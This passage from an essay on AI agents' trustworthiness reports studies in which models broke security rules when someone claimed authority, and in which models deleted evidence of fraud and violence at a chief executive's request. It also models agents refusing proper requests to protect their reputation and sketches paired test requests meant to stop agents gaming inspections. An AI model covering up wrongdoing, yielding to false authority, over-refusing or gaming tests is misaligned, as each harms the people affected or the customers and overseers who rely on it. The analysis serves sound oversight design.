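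| GPT-5 | 99% | 40% | 63% | 71% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 36% | 49% | 55% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 30% | 46% | 52% | 39% |

Claimed authority lowered compliance the most, by 49 percentage points on average. The models could evidently follow the rules, since they kept nearly all of them without pressure. Some of these breaches may be less serious than they look, since a real chief executive may have the power to waive some internal security rules.

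When the researchers combined authority with urgency, 12 models followed 18% to 52% of the rules but completed 82% to 98% of their tasks. A customer who saw only the finished work would have had little sign that the models had broken rules.

Under combined pressure, GPT-4o kept 72% of the rules as a single agent but 39% in a team where a coordinator divided up the work. The researchers suggest that each agent in the team focused on its own part and lost sight of the overall policy. A single agent's record may therefore be a poor guide to how a team built on the same model will behave.

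These models are now old, and newer ones may resist pressure better. Still, the results are a good reason to make an agent verify a claim of authority through a separate channel before acting on it. An agent's good record in ordinary work is weak evidence of what it will do when someone claims to be its boss.

### Pressure from the agent's own operator

Checking identity doesn't help when the improper request comes from the operator. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) had 16 models monitor staff messages at a fictional bank, with instructions to obey the chief executive and protect the bank's profits. The messages suggested that an employee had found evidence of fraud, confronted the chief executive and been badly hurt. The chief executive then asked each model to delete the employee's messages.

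The models deleted evidence in 105 of 160 runs. In 85 of those, they explicitly reasoned about the fraud or violence they were covering up. Seven models complied in all ten of their runs, including GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and Mistral Large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never complied, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in every run.

Since 11 of the 16 models behaved the same way in every run, a few tests like this could reveal a lot about a model's type. But Rivasseau used one scenario with the same wording each time, and some models may have recognised it as a test. The instructions also put profit and obedience first, so the results don't show what the models would do under more balanced instructions.

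Reputation may even make this problem worse. Some operators want AI henchmen, so a developer may gain business if its models are known for doing as they are told.

In California, motorists choose and pay the garages that test their cars' emissions. As with credit-rating agencies, a reputation for leniency can attract business to these garages. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* reports that motorists were 30% more likely to return to a garage where they had passed than to one where they had failed. Demand also depended on a garage's failure rate across all its customers.

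For the opposite incentive to exist, those the agent could harm need to see how it responds to improper instructions from its operator. A platform could test this and publish the results so that restaurants could avoid agents that failed. It would have to repeat the tests whenever an agent's configuration changed.

### When looking firm becomes the problem

An agent can also refuse too much. Suppliers sometimes have a good reason to ask the kitchen agent to skip an inspection, for example because an independent engineer has just checked the same fridge. If restaurants can see that the agent skipped the inspection but not why, they can't tell a justified waiver from giving in to a threat.

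Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, show how much damage concern for reputation can do. In their model, as Wolitzky explains it, a motorist hires a mechanic to find out whether a car needs a tune-up or a new engine. A bad mechanic always replaces the engine. A good one wants to do the right repair, but later customers see only which repair each car got. After replacing several engines that needed it, a good mechanic may do only a tune-up on a car that needs an engine, to avoid being taken for a bad mechanic.

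Suppose half of all requests to skip an inspection are proper. The right decision is worth $100 to the restaurant and the wrong one costs it $200. A bad agent grants every request, while a good one values the restaurant's gains and losses as its own. By chance, the good agent has received a long run of proper requests and granted them all. If it granted one more, restaurants would conclude that it is bad and never hire it again.

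If the next request is also proper, granting it earns the agent $100 now and nothing afterwards. Refusing it costs the agent $200 now, but proves that the agent isn't bad and lets it earn $100 in every later period. The agent does better to refuse if its discount factor is above 0.75.

Restaurants can foresee this. An agent that refuses every request, proper or not, loses them $50 on average, so they won't hire it. But if they stop hiring it at that point, the previous waiver would already end its business, so the agent has the same reason to refuse then. Repeating this reasoning for each earlier waiver shows that restaurants will hardly ever hire even a good agent. Ely and Välimäki prove that a very patient agent loses nearly all the value of its work in this way, even if bad agents are rare.

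This extreme conclusion depends on extreme conditions. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2002), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, identify two main ones. Customers must be free not to hire the agent, and anything the agent could do to make them want to hire it must have some chance of making it look like a bad agent.

Ely and Välimäki find that the loss is avoidable when customers also have long-term interests. A restaurant chain, for example, might accept some risk on one order to learn whether an agent is worth keeping. The problem also disappears if enough agents make the right decision whatever it does to their reputations. With the numbers above, restaurants would always hire if they thought more than a third of agents were like this.

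### Recording wrongful refusals

A more direct solution is for the record to show whether each request was proper. The good agent's justified waivers would then no longer count against it, so it would not need to refuse a proper request to prove itself.

Suppose two agents each receive 1,000 requests, of which 50 are improper. Giving in to an improper request costs $2,000, and refusing a proper one costs $50.

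| | Strict agent | Discerning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Improper requests granted | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Proper requests refused | 190 of 950 | 19 of 950 |
| Total cost | $9,500 | $4,950 |

A record that counted only improper concessions would rank the strict agent first, even though that agent costs customers nearly twice as much as the discerning one. If each improper concession cost $5,000, the discerning agent's total would rise to $10,950 and the strict agent would be the better choice. The record should therefore show the two error rates separately, so customers can weigh them by what they have at stake.

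Somebody has to decide which requests were proper. Suppliers will call many justified refusals wrongful, and the operator will say the opposite. A reviewer independent of both could examine a random sample of granted and refused requests, along with what the agent knew at the time. Unfinished work alone isn't enough evidence of a wrongful refusal. For example, the single GPT-4o agent in *Beyond Goodhart's Law* kept more rules than the team but completed 89% of its tasks, compared with the team's 97%. Those figures don't show whether it refused anything it should have done.

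Inspectors can avoid much of this difficulty by sending test requests, since they know in advance which ones are proper. They should pair each improper request with a proper one that looks similar, such as a waiver request backed by a forged engineer's report and another backed by a genuine report. If every test were improper, an agent could pass by refusing anything that looked like a test.

An unsure agent can also pause and ask someone with authority to decide. The register should list these cases separately, along with the delay and whom the agent asked. Otherwise, an agent could avoid both kinds of error by referring every request to its operator, and restaurants would have to wait for a person to answer each one.
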